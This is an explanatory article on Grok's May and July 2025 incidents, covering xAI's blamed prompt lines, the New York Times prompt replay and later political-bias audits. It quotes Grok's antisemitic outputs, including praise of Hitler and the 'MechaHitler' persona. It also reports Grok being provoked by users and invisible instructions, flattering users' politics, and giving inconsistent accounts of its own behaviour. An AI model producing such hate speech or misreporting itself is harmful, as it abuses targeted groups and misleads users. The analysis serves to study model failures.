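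xAI's May statement did not name the person responsible. The phrase "rogue employee" came from Grok, in a joking reply to a user. xAI did not directly say that an employee made the change, but implied it by promising tighter controls on employees. Babuschkin had explicitly denied in February that Musk was involved, but the May statement contains no such denial. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* suggested that Musk might be responsible, noting that 3:15 AM in California was early afternoon in Qatar, which he was visiting with Trump. It acknowledged that it had no proof, and that employees who saw Grok correcting their boss might have acted on their own.

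xAI also withheld the edited text. It published the prompts it was using after the repair but not the instruction it had removed, so outside researchers cannot put that instruction back into the prompt and see what it does.

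## What caused Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025?

Eight weeks after the South African episode, @grok praised Adolf Hitler on X. xAI had withheld the wording of the May edit, but this time it published the instructions it blamed and said that experiments had linked the behavior to three of the lines. The instructions were active for 16 hours on 7 and 8 July. Grok's first antisemitic replies came two days before they took effect, so xAI's account doesn't explain the whole episode.

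### From 4 July to 12 July

Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media". On 21 June he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements, which he planned to use in training. The replies Czopek collected include claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths.

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced, "We have improved @Grok significantly," without saying what had changed. Two days later, *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’* (Ha, 2025) reported a new slant in Grok's answers. In one thread, a user asked what people learn that makes films impossible to enjoy, and Grok listed "anti-white stereotypes, forced diversity, or historical revisionism". Another user asked whether a particular group was responsible, and Grok named Jewish executives. Fast Company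 (2025) dates the exchange to Saturday. eWeek reported that in June Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" of the media antisemitic.

On Sunday 6 July, at 7:01 PM Eastern time, xAI added several lines to the system prompt that it publishes on GitHub. In one, it told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. In another, it allowed "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The Verge reported the new lines in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* and noted that xAI might have made other changes without publishing them.

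The update that xAI later blamed went live at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning. At about 3:13 PM Pacific on Tuesday 8 July, some 16 hours after the update, xAI disabled @grok. It deleted the "politically incorrect" line from GitHub that night, and for a while the account answered only with images, The Decoder reported. On 9 July Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X without giving a reason, and xAI launched Grok 4. xAI apologized and published a technical explanation on 12 July.

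The best-known posts of 8 July concerned an X account named Cindy Steinberg, which a troll had apparently set up to provoke people. The account had celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods and called white children "future fascists". According to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s New and Improved AI Tool Is Spouting Antisemitic Hate*, a user asked Grok to identify someone in a TikTok video. Grok named Steinberg and added, "that surname? Every damn time, as they say", a phrase antisemites use about Jewish names. Asked which 20th-century figure would deal best with the problem, it answered "Adolf Hitler, no question". When a user asked why, it said Hitler would round people up and use "camps and worse".

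Grok also called itself MechaHitler, a name from the 1992 video game Wolfenstein 3D. The blogger thezvi implies in *No, Grok, No* that a user had made it choose between that name and "Gigajew". A bipartisan letter from members of Congress to Musk, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (U.S. Senate, 2025), says that Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

### The three lines xAI blamed

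xAI's *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th* attributes the posts to a change in code that runs before the model receives its input. The change made this code add eleven "deprecated" instructions, which xAI no longer meant to use. Several were harmless, such as instructions to reply in the language of the post and leave out links. Others told the model to be "maximally based", slang for holding unpopular opinions without apology, and to mention any news or backstory related to the post. Another told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" of mainstream authority and had also appeared in the prompt that xAI published in May.

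xAI then ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to find which part causes an effect. With a prompt, this could mean replaying the same X threads several times, each time leaving out a different line, and checking whether the hateful replies become rarer. xAI said that its ablations and other experiments identified three lines.

| Line in the old instructions | Effect according to xAI |
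|---|---|
| The model is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" | No separate effect named; xAI blamed it together with the other two |
| "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." | The model put agreement with earlier posts in the thread, even "unsavory" ones, ahead of answering responsibly or refusing |
| "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the post already says | In some cases the model ignored its "core values" and gave unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user |

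The table matches lines to effects slightly more neatly than xAI did. xAI tied only the instruction about tone to a separate effect. It attributed the loss of core values to all three lines, though its wording about engaging the user points to the third. It also said that the three lines together reinforced any leanings users had already brought out in a thread, including hate speech.

xAI published no figures. It did not say how many threads it replayed, how often the hateful replies appeared with each line removed, or whether any single line was enough to produce them. These omissions matter because instructions can work in combination. If an instruction to match the thread's tone produced hate speech only alongside permission to offend, removing either one would stop it, and each would look like the cause.

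xAI also gave no result for the "maximally based" line. In the MechaHitler exchange, Grok described itself as engineered for "maximum based output". In another reply, quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025), Grok joked that if Musk wiped its mind that night, "at least I'll die based". The slang is common on X, so Grok may have picked it up from users, but one would also expect such replies if the old instructions were in the model's input.

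In its statement, xAI says that before a new model goes live as @grok, staff test it with the account's prompt and tools, try to provoke harmful answers, and simulate the range of people who use X. xAI did not say whether the code update skipped these tests or passed them. In their letter, members of Congress asked whether the company had seen any sign of antisemitism before release and whether it had followed a different process for the July update.

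### From a hostile thread to a hostile reply

xAI's explanation depends on the posts above a request, which can reach the model along with the system prompt. If those posts are angry and full of a particular meme, the model becomes likelier to continue with the meme.

A model's system prompt and training normally discourage it from joining in abuse, so it can describe an abusive thread politely and factually. Grok's old instructions told it to match the tone of the post and made no exception for abusive posts. In the Steinberg thread, that tone came from X users attacking the account. According to Newser's *Musk's Chatbot Begins Calling Itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), which summarizes Rolling Stone's reporting, Grok had apparently absorbed a large amount of antisemitic abuse aimed at it.

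The other lines ruled out milder replies. Grok could have answered the request to identify the person in the video with just a name. But it was also instructed to avoid "stating the obvious", not to repeat the post, and to be engaging, so it had to add a comment. Permission to offend made a remark about a Jewish surname more acceptable than it would otherwise have been.

Once Grok had posted the remark, the model could receive its own antisemitic post as input along with the users' posts, under an instruction to match the users' tone. The Daily Dot (2025) reports that the reply went viral on Tuesday and that "things only got worse" when people asked Grok to elaborate. A user who asked which historical figure should deal with "this problem" was asking a question that already assumed the antisemitic premise. thezvi describes the same kind of loop, in which a model that has begun to produce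 extreme statements then predicts what someone who makes such statements would say next.

This reconstruction rests on xAI's description and public posts, because nobody outside the company has the exact text that reached the model. The sequence fits the replies in the Steinberg thread well but others less well, since CNN's *X’s AI chatbot Grok is making antisemitic posts* (2025) also found antisemitic tropes in unrelated replies. The instruction to mention related news may have led Grok to bring up the flood story in other conversations, but xAI did not list that instruction among the causes.

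### The published "politically incorrect" line

Many early reports blamed the instruction xAI added to its public prompt on 6 July. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that a single sentence "can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people". He predicted that telling a chatbot to be politically incorrect would bring a flood of such posts. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, gave a similar explanation in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). He said that models do not precisely understand their system prompts and that the changes appeared to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content.

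The timing makes this line an unlikely main cause. xAI published it more than a day before the code update, and reports from the first days describe partisan answers more than Nazi ones. On the morning of 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) was still describing a rightward tilt, citing a reply that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". According to The Decoder, xAI also kept a version of the line in the prompts it published after the apology, adding a requirement that such claims rest on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", so the company evidently did not think the line had caused the outbreak.

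The line may still have contributed to the earlier replies. In the Hollywood thread, Grok wrote that the claims about bias were "substantiated by extensive critiques" and that critics "substantiate" the influence of Jewish executives. The published line has similar wording, allowing politically incorrect claims if they are "well substantiated". If the similarity is not a coincidence, xAI was already using the line on Saturday, before it appeared on GitHub.

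Retrieval may also have contributed to the change. After Grok's answer about Democrats, someone checked the published prompts, found them unchanged, and suspected the sources that Grok was retrieving. That answer relied on the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Wyatt Walls, who had traced the February instruction, noted on 8 July that xAI had made a much larger change two days earlier, removing lines that told Grok to be cautious about X posts and search results. Without those lines, Grok would have been more likely to accept claims made in hostile threads. xAI did not mention the removal in its 12 July statement.

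### Unannounced retraining

Musk had said that xAI would retrain Grok because it had learned from "far too much garbage", and he asked for "divisive facts" to supply new material. Documents in Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* show that xAI told its "tutors", the workers who rate and write training examples, to look out for "woke ideology". The improvement Musk announced on 4 July therefore plausibly included fine-tuning. Experts told The American Prospect (2025) that Musk was almost certainly changing the system prompt, fine-tuning Grok on human ratings, or both, to move it to the right.

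Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who once led an applied research team at Twitter, thought a change in training was the more likely cause. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* he argued that a company would normally prevent hate speech through further training or a separate detection model. He said that relying on one line in a system prompt to keep Grok from Nazi rhetoric would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape".

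Messing spoke before xAI published the old instructions, so he was comparing retraining with the mild public line. The three lines xAI later named are a stronger alternative explanation. His argument about safeguards still holds, though, because a model trained more firmly against hate speech might have refused the same instructions.

A model fine-tuned before 4 July could have produced both the partisan answers and the Hollywood replies that weekend. That fine-tuning doesn't by itself explain why Grok went from insinuation to praising Hitler within a day, by Tuesday. Either xAI changed the weights again on Monday night or something else changed. The way the episode ended doesn't show which, because xAI took @grok offline, deleted the line from its public system prompt and launched a new model within about a day.

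Grok gave different explanations for the posts. At about 6 PM Eastern on 8 July, it called them "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration", which would suggest a fault in the weights. In other replies, it credited Musk with "dialed down the woke filters". These explanations are no better as evidence than its accounts of its instructions in May.

### Provocation by users

On 9 July Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". He later blamed "a system prompt regression that allowed people to manipulate Grok into saying crazy things", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*. A regression is a fault that an update introduces into working software, so his later explanation agrees with xAI's account of the code.

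Some of the evidence supports him. The questions about a 20th-century figure and about who ran Hollywood were both leading. A message to Grok can also contain invisible instructions, as thezvi warns, so a screenshot may not show everything the user sent. People who wanted a shocking reply could try repeatedly and post only the worst result.

But users had been trying to provoke Grok since its release, so provocation alone cannot explain why they succeeded so much more on 8 July than in June. It also doesn't easily explain the first Steinberg reply, because the user had only asked who was in a video. Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. Messing thought Musk's explanation had some validity but did not account for all the replies. Provocation is better understood as part of xAI's explanation, because the instructions made Grok follow the mood of a thread,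 including the mood set by users who were provoking it.

### X posts in the training data

Hall and Messing both pointed out that a model could not imitate antisemitic writing if it had never seen any. Mahadevan noted that xAI trained Grok partly on posts from X. Messing said the training material might have become more hateful as X relaxed its moderation, but that nobody could be sure without knowing what was in it.

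Training data can explain why Grok was able to use the "every damn time" meme, but not why it started using it on a particular Tuesday, because pretraining is slow and had finished long before. Other companies also pretrain their models on large collections of web text. Whatever Grok learned from X, its training data also included enough conventional writing for it to reject the idea of Jewish control in June.

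xAI said old code had made @grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", referring to posts that @grok received while it was answering. Accounts of the episode sometimes confuse these with posts in the training data. Private Eye quoted xAI's remark and summed it up as "garbage in, garbage out". If xAI was right, the most direct fix was to remove the instructions rather than clean up the training data.

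Two successive changes explain the evidence better than any single cause. By Saturday 5 July, Grok had become more partisan and more likely to repeat old claims about Jews, possibly because of a prompt edit that xAI had not yet published, different sources, fine-tuning, or several of these. Then on Monday night, the old instructions made the account imitate the threads around it. xAI has admitted the second change and described it in detail, but did not explain in its statement what it had "improved" on 4 July.

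### The claim that the model was not at fault

xAI wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" and that no other service running on a Grok model was affected. If both claims are true, 8 July offers a natural comparison, in which one model behaved normally under one set of instructions and praised Hitler under another. That would be unusually good evidence that a deployment-level change can transform a chatbot's behavior, because the weights would be the same in both cases.

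Some observations are consistent with xAI's explanation. thezvi wrote that, by all reports, only the public Grok had gone wrong, not the private one. But @grok and the private app differed in the posts they received as well as in their instructions, which weakens the comparison a little. A model that tends to imitate was less likely to go wrong in the app, where a user's conversation doesn't begin beneath a thread of other people's abuse.

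Private conversations are also harder to check. Anyone could see and share a bad reply from @grok, but only the user saw a bad reply in the app, so a lack of screenshots is only weak evidence that the app gave no such replies. Outsiders also could not confirm that the app, the API and the X account were using the same weights that day.

A better comparison would use only @grok's replies to similar threads before and after 11 PM on 7 July. The replies were public, so a researcher who had saved them could have counted how often antisemitic remarks appeared before and after the update. This is much harder now because xAI removed many of the worst posts. The Hollywood replies show that @grok made some antisemitic remarks before the update.

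The phrase "independent of the underlying language model" also covers two claims. The first, that nobody changed the weights on the night of 7 July, is likely, given how fast the behavior appeared. The second, that the weights had nothing to do with the result, cannot be right, because the model still had to generate the replies. thezvi was "very confident" that adding the public "politically incorrect" line to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have produced anything similar, but he reported no test and was judging that line, not the three that xAI blamed. Still, models do differ in how far they will follow a bad instruction.

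xAI's own statements pulled in different directions. On 8 July the Grok account posted that feedback from users let the company "update the model where training could be improved". Four days later the company blamed only the code. Musk later acknowledged that it was "surprisingly hard" to steer between a Grok he considered too "woke" and a MechaHitler, according to Private Eye. If that is so, deleting eleven old lines removed one trigger and left a more general difficulty with the model in place.

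### Attempts to reproduce the replies

After 12 July, outsiders had much of what they needed to test xAI's explanation. They had the eleven lines, and Grok 3 had been available to developers through the API since April. They could have put the lines in a system prompt, added a hostile thread, and counted the antisemitic replies, then repeated the test, removing a different line each time. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

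The experiment could not have reproduced @grok exactly. Commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, noted that xAI had quoted instructions that never appeared in its GitHub repository, and concluded that the published prompts did not match the live ones. The "extremely skeptical" line is an exception, since xAI had published it in May. An experimenter would therefore have had to guess at the rest of @grok's prompt on 8 July. xAI's own additions to API conversations might also have affected the result. Even so, an increase in hateful replies when the three lines were present would have supported the company's account, and no increase would have cast doubt on it.

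According to Informed Comment (2025), researchers had run a similar test after the May episode. They began their requests with text telling the model to always treat claims of white genocide as true and to cite "Kill the Boer", and it gave replies like Grok's. A short instruction could therefore have been enough to produce Grok's replies in May, though the test does not show that xAI's unpublished instruction had the same wording.

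CNN ran the closest thing to an outside test in July, but on a different model, Grok 4. Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt ‘White Nationalist Tone’ During Experiment* describes how the correspondent asked the model to adopt that tone. Grok 4 complied, called Jews "the ultimate string-pullers" and warned the user to be careful around them. CNN got similar results when it repeated the experiment several times over several days. This supports Musk's complaint about compliance, and it suggests that the weakness did not depend on the deleted instructions, since a user could ask for the tone directly. It does little to explain the first Steinberg reply, where nobody had asked for such a tone. By that Sunday, Grok 4 no longer answered the prompt the same way. xAI did not respond to CNN's request for comment, so it is unclear whether the company had changed the system prompt,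 a filter or the model.

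## How far did Grok's political answers move when only the prompt changed?

For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, published in September 2025, New York Times reporters asked Grok the same 41 political questions under a series of its past system prompts and compared the answers. Nobody published a similar test of the old instructions behind the July posts.

The questions came from NORC at the University of Chicago, which conducts opinion surveys. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the Times reporters queried Grok through the API, using the prompts that xAI had given the public Grok on X at various dates. This let them change the prompt while keeping the questions fixed, whereas on X the model, the posts it retrieves and the people asking can all change in the same week as the prompt.

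By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. The updates had moved its answers to the left on about a third of the questions, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

The new prompts moved Grok's answers in that last third, on social issues, to the left, the opposite of what Musk wanted. According to the Times's passage, which FlowingData reproduced, the answers "had moved to the left". heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* also reported that they had become more left-wing. The Decoder instead wrote that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, which would mean that the prompts had failed to move those answers.

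### Runs, scoring and chance

heise reported that the Times asked its questions repeatedly, and WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) put the total at thousands of answers. Six versions of Grok would give 246 answers per round, so 2,000 answers would mean about eight rounds. None of these accounts gives the exact number of runs, explains how the reporters scored an answer as left or right, or names the model.

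The choice of model matters most because xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, in the middle of the period. If the reporters ran every prompt on one model, the differences between the answers come from the prompts. If they ran each prompt on the model in use at the time, some of the shift may come from Grok 4.

The published result also gives the direction of the changes but not their size, so a small change of emphasis and a complete reversal could each count as one answer moving right. Chance could also produce some of the imbalance. If 22 of the 41 answers had moved right and 14 left, which would fit the reported shares of more than half and a third, random drift alone would produce a rightward split at least that lopsided about one time in eight. The repeated runs make random drift less likely, as does the pattern by subject, since random drift would not separate economic questions from social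 ones.

### The prompts, edit by edit

xAI changed the prompt several times in the ten days after 6 July. Neumann and colleagues reproduce some of the edits with their dates on GitHub, which can differ by a day from the dates in press reports.

| Prompt | Main instructions on politics | Grok's answers in the Times analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Be skeptical; do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media | Declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent |
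| 6 July | Assume subjective media viewpoints are biased; do not avoid well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims | Associated the left with more violent incidents |
| 8–9 July | "Politically incorrect" line deleted | Shifted markedly left |
| 11–12 July | Act independently; do not blindly trust mainstream media; may be politically incorrect | To the right of earlier answers on more than half the questions |
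| 15 July | Rely on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok | Not given by The Decoder or heise |

Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, considered the July wording more aggressive than May's (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). The May prompt told the model not to trust the media automatically, while the July prompt told it what to conclude about subjective media views before it had read any.

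Grok's answers shifted left when xAI deleted the permission to be politically incorrect from the prompt, after @grok's antisemitic posts. heise describes this shift as the one exception to a conservative trend that had run since May, and says that xAI reversed it within days. If the prompt was driving the answers, one would expect them to move left after the deletion and right after the next prompt. A slow change in training would be unlikely to reverse direction twice in a week.

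xAI's next prompt restored the deleted permission in new words and described the model as "not afraid to make fair and rational criticisms". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reported that the prompt also instructed Grok not to simply echo consensus views, to trust its own "knowledge and values", and always to assume bias in the media and on X.

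Accounts of the 15 July edit conflict. The Decoder wrote that xAI brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported that the company had removed that permission, along with a line about Grok's "fantastic" dry humor. Both accounts could be right if xAI deleted the wording of 12 July and restored the wording of 6 July. That explanation fits the new prompt BusinessGhana quotes, which contains the July instruction to assume that subjective media views are biased.

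### Three changed answers

Grok's answer on political violence changed soon after Musk complained. On 17 June, Grok wrote on X that right-wing attacks accounted for most deadly incidents, citing Reuters and the GAO, a US government audit office. It added that biased reporting might distort perceptions. Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to Fix Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* reported that Musk replied, "Major fail, as this is objectively false," and said he was working on it. The Decoder noted that several studies support what Grok had written.

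When the Times asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok under the 16 May prompt said it could not answer "without neutral statistics". Under the 6 July prompt, it made a claim that suited Musk, replying that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". This does not strictly contradict Grok's June answer on X, because the July answer was about incidents and the June answer was about deaths.

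Grok's June answer on X was much more definite than the answer the Times got through the API with the 16 May prompt, even though it came a month after that prompt and three weeks before the July edit. The wording of the question, the thread or the search results may explain the difference, or xAI may have edited the prompt in the month between.

According to The Decoder, Grok said on 8 July that there were "potentially infinite" genders, but by 11 July it was calling that idea "subjective fluff" and claiming that, scientifically, there were only two. xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line on 8 July, so the first answer probably comes from the brief leftward period. If so, comparing the two answers exaggerates how far Grok moved between May and mid-July, because the first came when Grok was at its most liberal and the second came after a strong push the other way. Grok also moved right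 on this social question, so its leftward movement on social issues was not uniform.

The third answer changed after Musk promised to fix it. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Its suggested remedies included teaching media literacy and regulating social media and AI platforms. On 10 July Musk apologized for "this idiotic response" and wrote, "Will fix in the morning," according to Latin Times' *Musk Rails Against Own Idiotic AI Chatbot Model*. WBUR reported that Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a subject on which Musk campaigns.

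The speed of the change suggests that xAI edited the prompt, and the company did issue new instructions on 11 July. But none of the instructions quoted from that prompt mentions birth rates. An instruction to distrust the media and the consensus could make a model less likely to answer "misinformation", since both commonly treat it as a concern, but it would not supply a different answer.

Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's opinions could explain why it chose fertility. According to xAI's account, which Willison quotes, when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI but was made by xAI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. A question about the greatest threat to civilization also asks for an opinion. If the model answered it the same way, the new answer came from retrieval and a trained habit as well as from the prompt. The Times's replay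 would rule this out if it produced the fertility answer with search switched off, but The Decoder and WBUR do not report whether it did.

### Grok without xAI's editorial instructions

The Times also put its questions to the version of Grok that xAI offers to businesses, which lacks the editorial instructions given to the public Grok on X. The answers from this version, which The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok", were much more neutral than the public Grok's and close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

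This comparison is the strongest evidence that the prompt caused the slant. Replaying old prompts shows that one set of instructions produces more conservative answers than another, which could be true even if xAI had already trained the model to lean right. A slant trained into the weights should have remained after the instructions were removed, but in the Times's test it mostly disappeared.

Hansen told Fortune that Grok had always been more right-leaning than other chatbots. That may be true of the Grok he and other users saw, which always came with xAI's instructions, even if the underlying model was not unusually right-leaning.

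The comparison works only if the business version ran on the same weights as the version that received the prompts, which the accounts do not confirm. "Unprompted" may also be too strong, because xAI has put safety text ahead of API conversations with at least one of its models. Removing the whole prompt also removes instructions about length, tone and format, not just the political ones. A prompt of similar length with no political content would make a better control, because it would show whether having any instructions at all makes answers less neutral.

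Grok's training still affects how it responds to a political instruction, which may be why some social answers moved left. Permission to be politically incorrect encourages a model to stop hedging, and the July prompt also instructed Grok to trust its own knowledge and values. The trained model may have leaned left on a question such as abortion while giving cautious answers, and less hedging would make that lean more visible. The same instruction could produce a conservative answer on taxes if the model could support conservative arguments more easily there. Nobody appears to have tested this by running each line of the prompt separately and counting how often Grok declined to take a side, as well as which side it took.

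### Differences between the test and X

The replay used xAI's published prompts, which may not have matched the live ones in July. If the live prompt contained other political instructions, the replay probably misestimated the size of the shift on X, though it still measured the effect of the published wording.

X users and app users also had different prompts. After xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from Grok 3's instructions, Willison found it still in Grok 4's. App users that week could therefore get a more provocative Grok than people tagging the account on X, so the Times's figures for one may not apply to the other.

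An API request also lacks the thread that can come with a question on X. A thread full of conservative or liberal posts might strengthen or cancel the prompt's effect. Over half the requests to Grok on X that *Asking Grok* (2026) examined were in languages other than English.

How a test asks its questions can also influence the answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that standard test questions imply a particular kind of questioner, and that models adjust their answers to what that person would prefer. This is a serious problem for placing Grok on the political spectrum, but a smaller one for the Times's comparison, because the questions gave the same clues about the questioner under each prompt. The prompt could still change how Grok responds to those clues, for instance if an instruction to distrust the mainstream made it less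 eager to please someone who sounded like a pollster.

A test that forbids balanced answers can also produce a political lean that a user would not see in an ordinary conversation. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, by the software company Promptfoo, tested Grok 4 through the API, among other models, and required one sentence of agreement or disagreement with no neutral answers. Some Grok prompts have allowed the model to ignore a user's demand for a particular format on subjective political questions, so the prompt can affect whether Grok goes along with a forced choice.

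### Measurements from 2026

Later studies tested the version of Grok that xAI offered at the time, or compared releases. They show Grok's political leanings but cannot separate the effect of the prompt from that of training.

In a June 2026 Washington Post test, Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones, on average. That result did not support an xAI spokesperson's claim to Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence". The Post asked chatbots for 30-word answers with personalization switched off, and a reporter recorded whether each answer included a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. The scoring depended on one reporter's judgment, and 30 words leave a model little space to present both sides.

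*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested whether Grok gives different answers to different people, which a single set of questions would miss. The study ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. The scripted users were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. Each user revealed that identity through small talk, asked a political question, pressed twice for a direct answer, and then asked the system to guess their ideology. Two language models from different developers scored the answers, and Timoneda checked their scores against human coding.

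On abortion, Grok moved toward the views of conservative users but gave liberal users centrist answers. It did the same on gun control, which the users had not yet mentioned, apparently because it had inferred their wider politics from their comments on abortion. Grok also accommodated climate skeptics more than the other systems did, although it mostly held to the scientific position.

Timoneda found that Grok 4.3 leaned significantly more conservative than Grok 3. On abortion, the newer version no longer accommodated liberal users but still accommodated conservative ones. Timoneda also describes Grok's average position as flat between releases, which is consistent with these findings only if that average covers more than the abortion answers. Both the weights and xAI's instructions may have changed between versions, and Timoneda acknowledges that outsiders usually cannot tell which step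 in a company's process produced a given behavior.

Grok's position on social issues may also have changed since the Times's test. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 propositions related to Sweden's 2026 election, scoring support as positive and opposition as negative. Grok scored −0.459 on introducing a third legal gender, while the other five models averaged +0.827. It scored +1.922 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, close to the +2 that the researchers assigned to two right-wing parties. Both answers are conservative, on the kind of issue where many of Grok's answers had moved left in July 2025. The Swedish test used different questions in a different country, so its results are not directly comparable with the Times's.

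Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia, is a separate product from the chatbot but provides a larger sample of text. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compared its biographies with Wikipedia's. For each sentence, the researchers estimated the probability that its author supported conservatives and subtracted the probability that the author supported liberals, then averaged the results. Grokipedia's version was further right for 89 percent of 572 Republican politicians, by 0.126 on average. The average difference was 0.001 for 590 Democrats and 0.002 across all 98,013 biographies that the researchers could match, so the overall average alone would show almost no slant.

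## Why can a few lines of instructions change so much?

In the Times's replay, a few new sentences in the prompt moved more than half of Grok's political answers to the right. xAI blamed three lines for the antisemitic posts. Neither result requires a change in what the model had learned. A language model calculates each reply from the text it is given, so the same weights can produce a very different reply when that text changes.

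### The reply as a probability

The calculation can be written as

p(answer | system prompt, conversation)

Here p stands for probability and the upright bar means "given". The expression is the probability that the model produces a particular answer, given the system prompt and the conversation. The *answer* is an exact sequence of words, so two phrasings of the same opinion have separate probabilities. The *system prompt* is the company's instructions. The *conversation* is the rest of the input, including the user's question, any search results, and the posts above the question on X.

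The model's weights are not in the expression, but they determine how the text on the right becomes a probability.

The model does not choose a whole answer at once. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, usually with some randomness, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added to the text. With s for the system prompt and c for the conversation, the probability of an answer is a product:

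p(answer | s, c) = p(token 1 | s, c) × p(token 2 | s, c, token 1) × p(token 3 | s, c, tokens 1 and 2) × …

The system prompt influences the probability of every token in the reply, and small influences multiply. If an instruction makes each token of a 20-token remark 1.3 times as likely, the whole remark becomes about 190 times as likely. The model's own words also become part of its input, so once a reply has opened with a sneer, the most likely next words are those that usually follow a sneer.

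### Why the company's text comes first

The formula does not rank the system prompt above the user's message, so companies have to train their models to give it priority. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this partly with examples in which the system prompt and the user conflict and the preferred reply follows the system prompt.

Mu and colleagues collected 1,850 real system prompts from OpenAI's store of custom chatbots and from HuggingChat, a free chatbot platform. For each prompt, they had a model write roughly five user messages that conflicted with it and five that did not. In part of the training, they paired a reply that followed the prompt with a worse one from a weaker model and trained toward the better reply. After this training, a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model followed system prompts better than OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on every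 benchmark. It also beat DeepSeek R1, a far larger Chinese model. DeepSeek's published input format puts the system prompt ahead of the conversation without marking where it begins, and the researchers concluded that following system prompts had not been a priority for the company.

They also tested a technique, classifier-free guidance, that isolates what a system prompt contributes. The model calculates the next token's probability twice, with the system prompt and without it, and the software exaggerates the difference. In its basic form, each token's score is

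log p(token | c) + γ × [log p(token | s, c) − log p(token | c)]

When γ is 1, the model behaves as usual. Suppose a token has a probability of 10 percent without the system prompt and 20 percent with it. Setting γ to 2 doubles its weight again, to 40 percent, and the software then rescales all the weights to add up to one. Mu and colleagues found that this method improved the ordinary Llama model on all their benchmarks but did little for the version they had already trained to follow system prompts.

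### From one trait to a whole character

Traits usually appear together in the text a model learns from. People who say they are not afraid to offend often share a vocabulary, favorite targets and a way of treating opponents, and a model trained to predict their writing learns these associations. An instruction to show one trait therefore makes the others more likely.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a rough picture of the effect. Suppose the model could write as an encyclopedia writer, a partisan columnist or a provocateur, with probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent under a neutral prompt and in a polite thread. Suppose also that the phrase "not afraid to offend" would fit 1 percent of encyclopedia writers, 10 percent of columnists and 60 percent of provocateurs, and that 10, 30 and 80 percent of them, respectively, would post in a hostile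 thread. Multiplying each starting probability by these figures and rescaling to 100 percent gives the following probabilities.

| Text the model receives | Encyclopedia writer | Partisan columnist | Provocateur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt, polite thread | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Permission to offend, polite thread | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Neutral prompt, hostile thread | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| Permission to offend, hostile thread | 11% | 32% | 57% |

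The numbers are invented, and a network does not contain a list of speakers, but the example shows how two cues that each leave the provocateur with less than half the probability can together make him the most likely speaker. Someone who tested the new instruction only on polite questions would underestimate its effect in a hostile thread.

Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) found this kind of spread in six commercial models. In *Position is Power*, they tested whether it matters where a model learns who the user is. They wrote 50 descriptions of people, covering race, religion, politics, union membership, health and sexuality. In one condition, the system prompt told the model who the user was. In another, the system prompt was generic and the user said, for example, "I am a socialist." Each model then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each of the 50 audiences, producing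 2,500 descriptions per condition.

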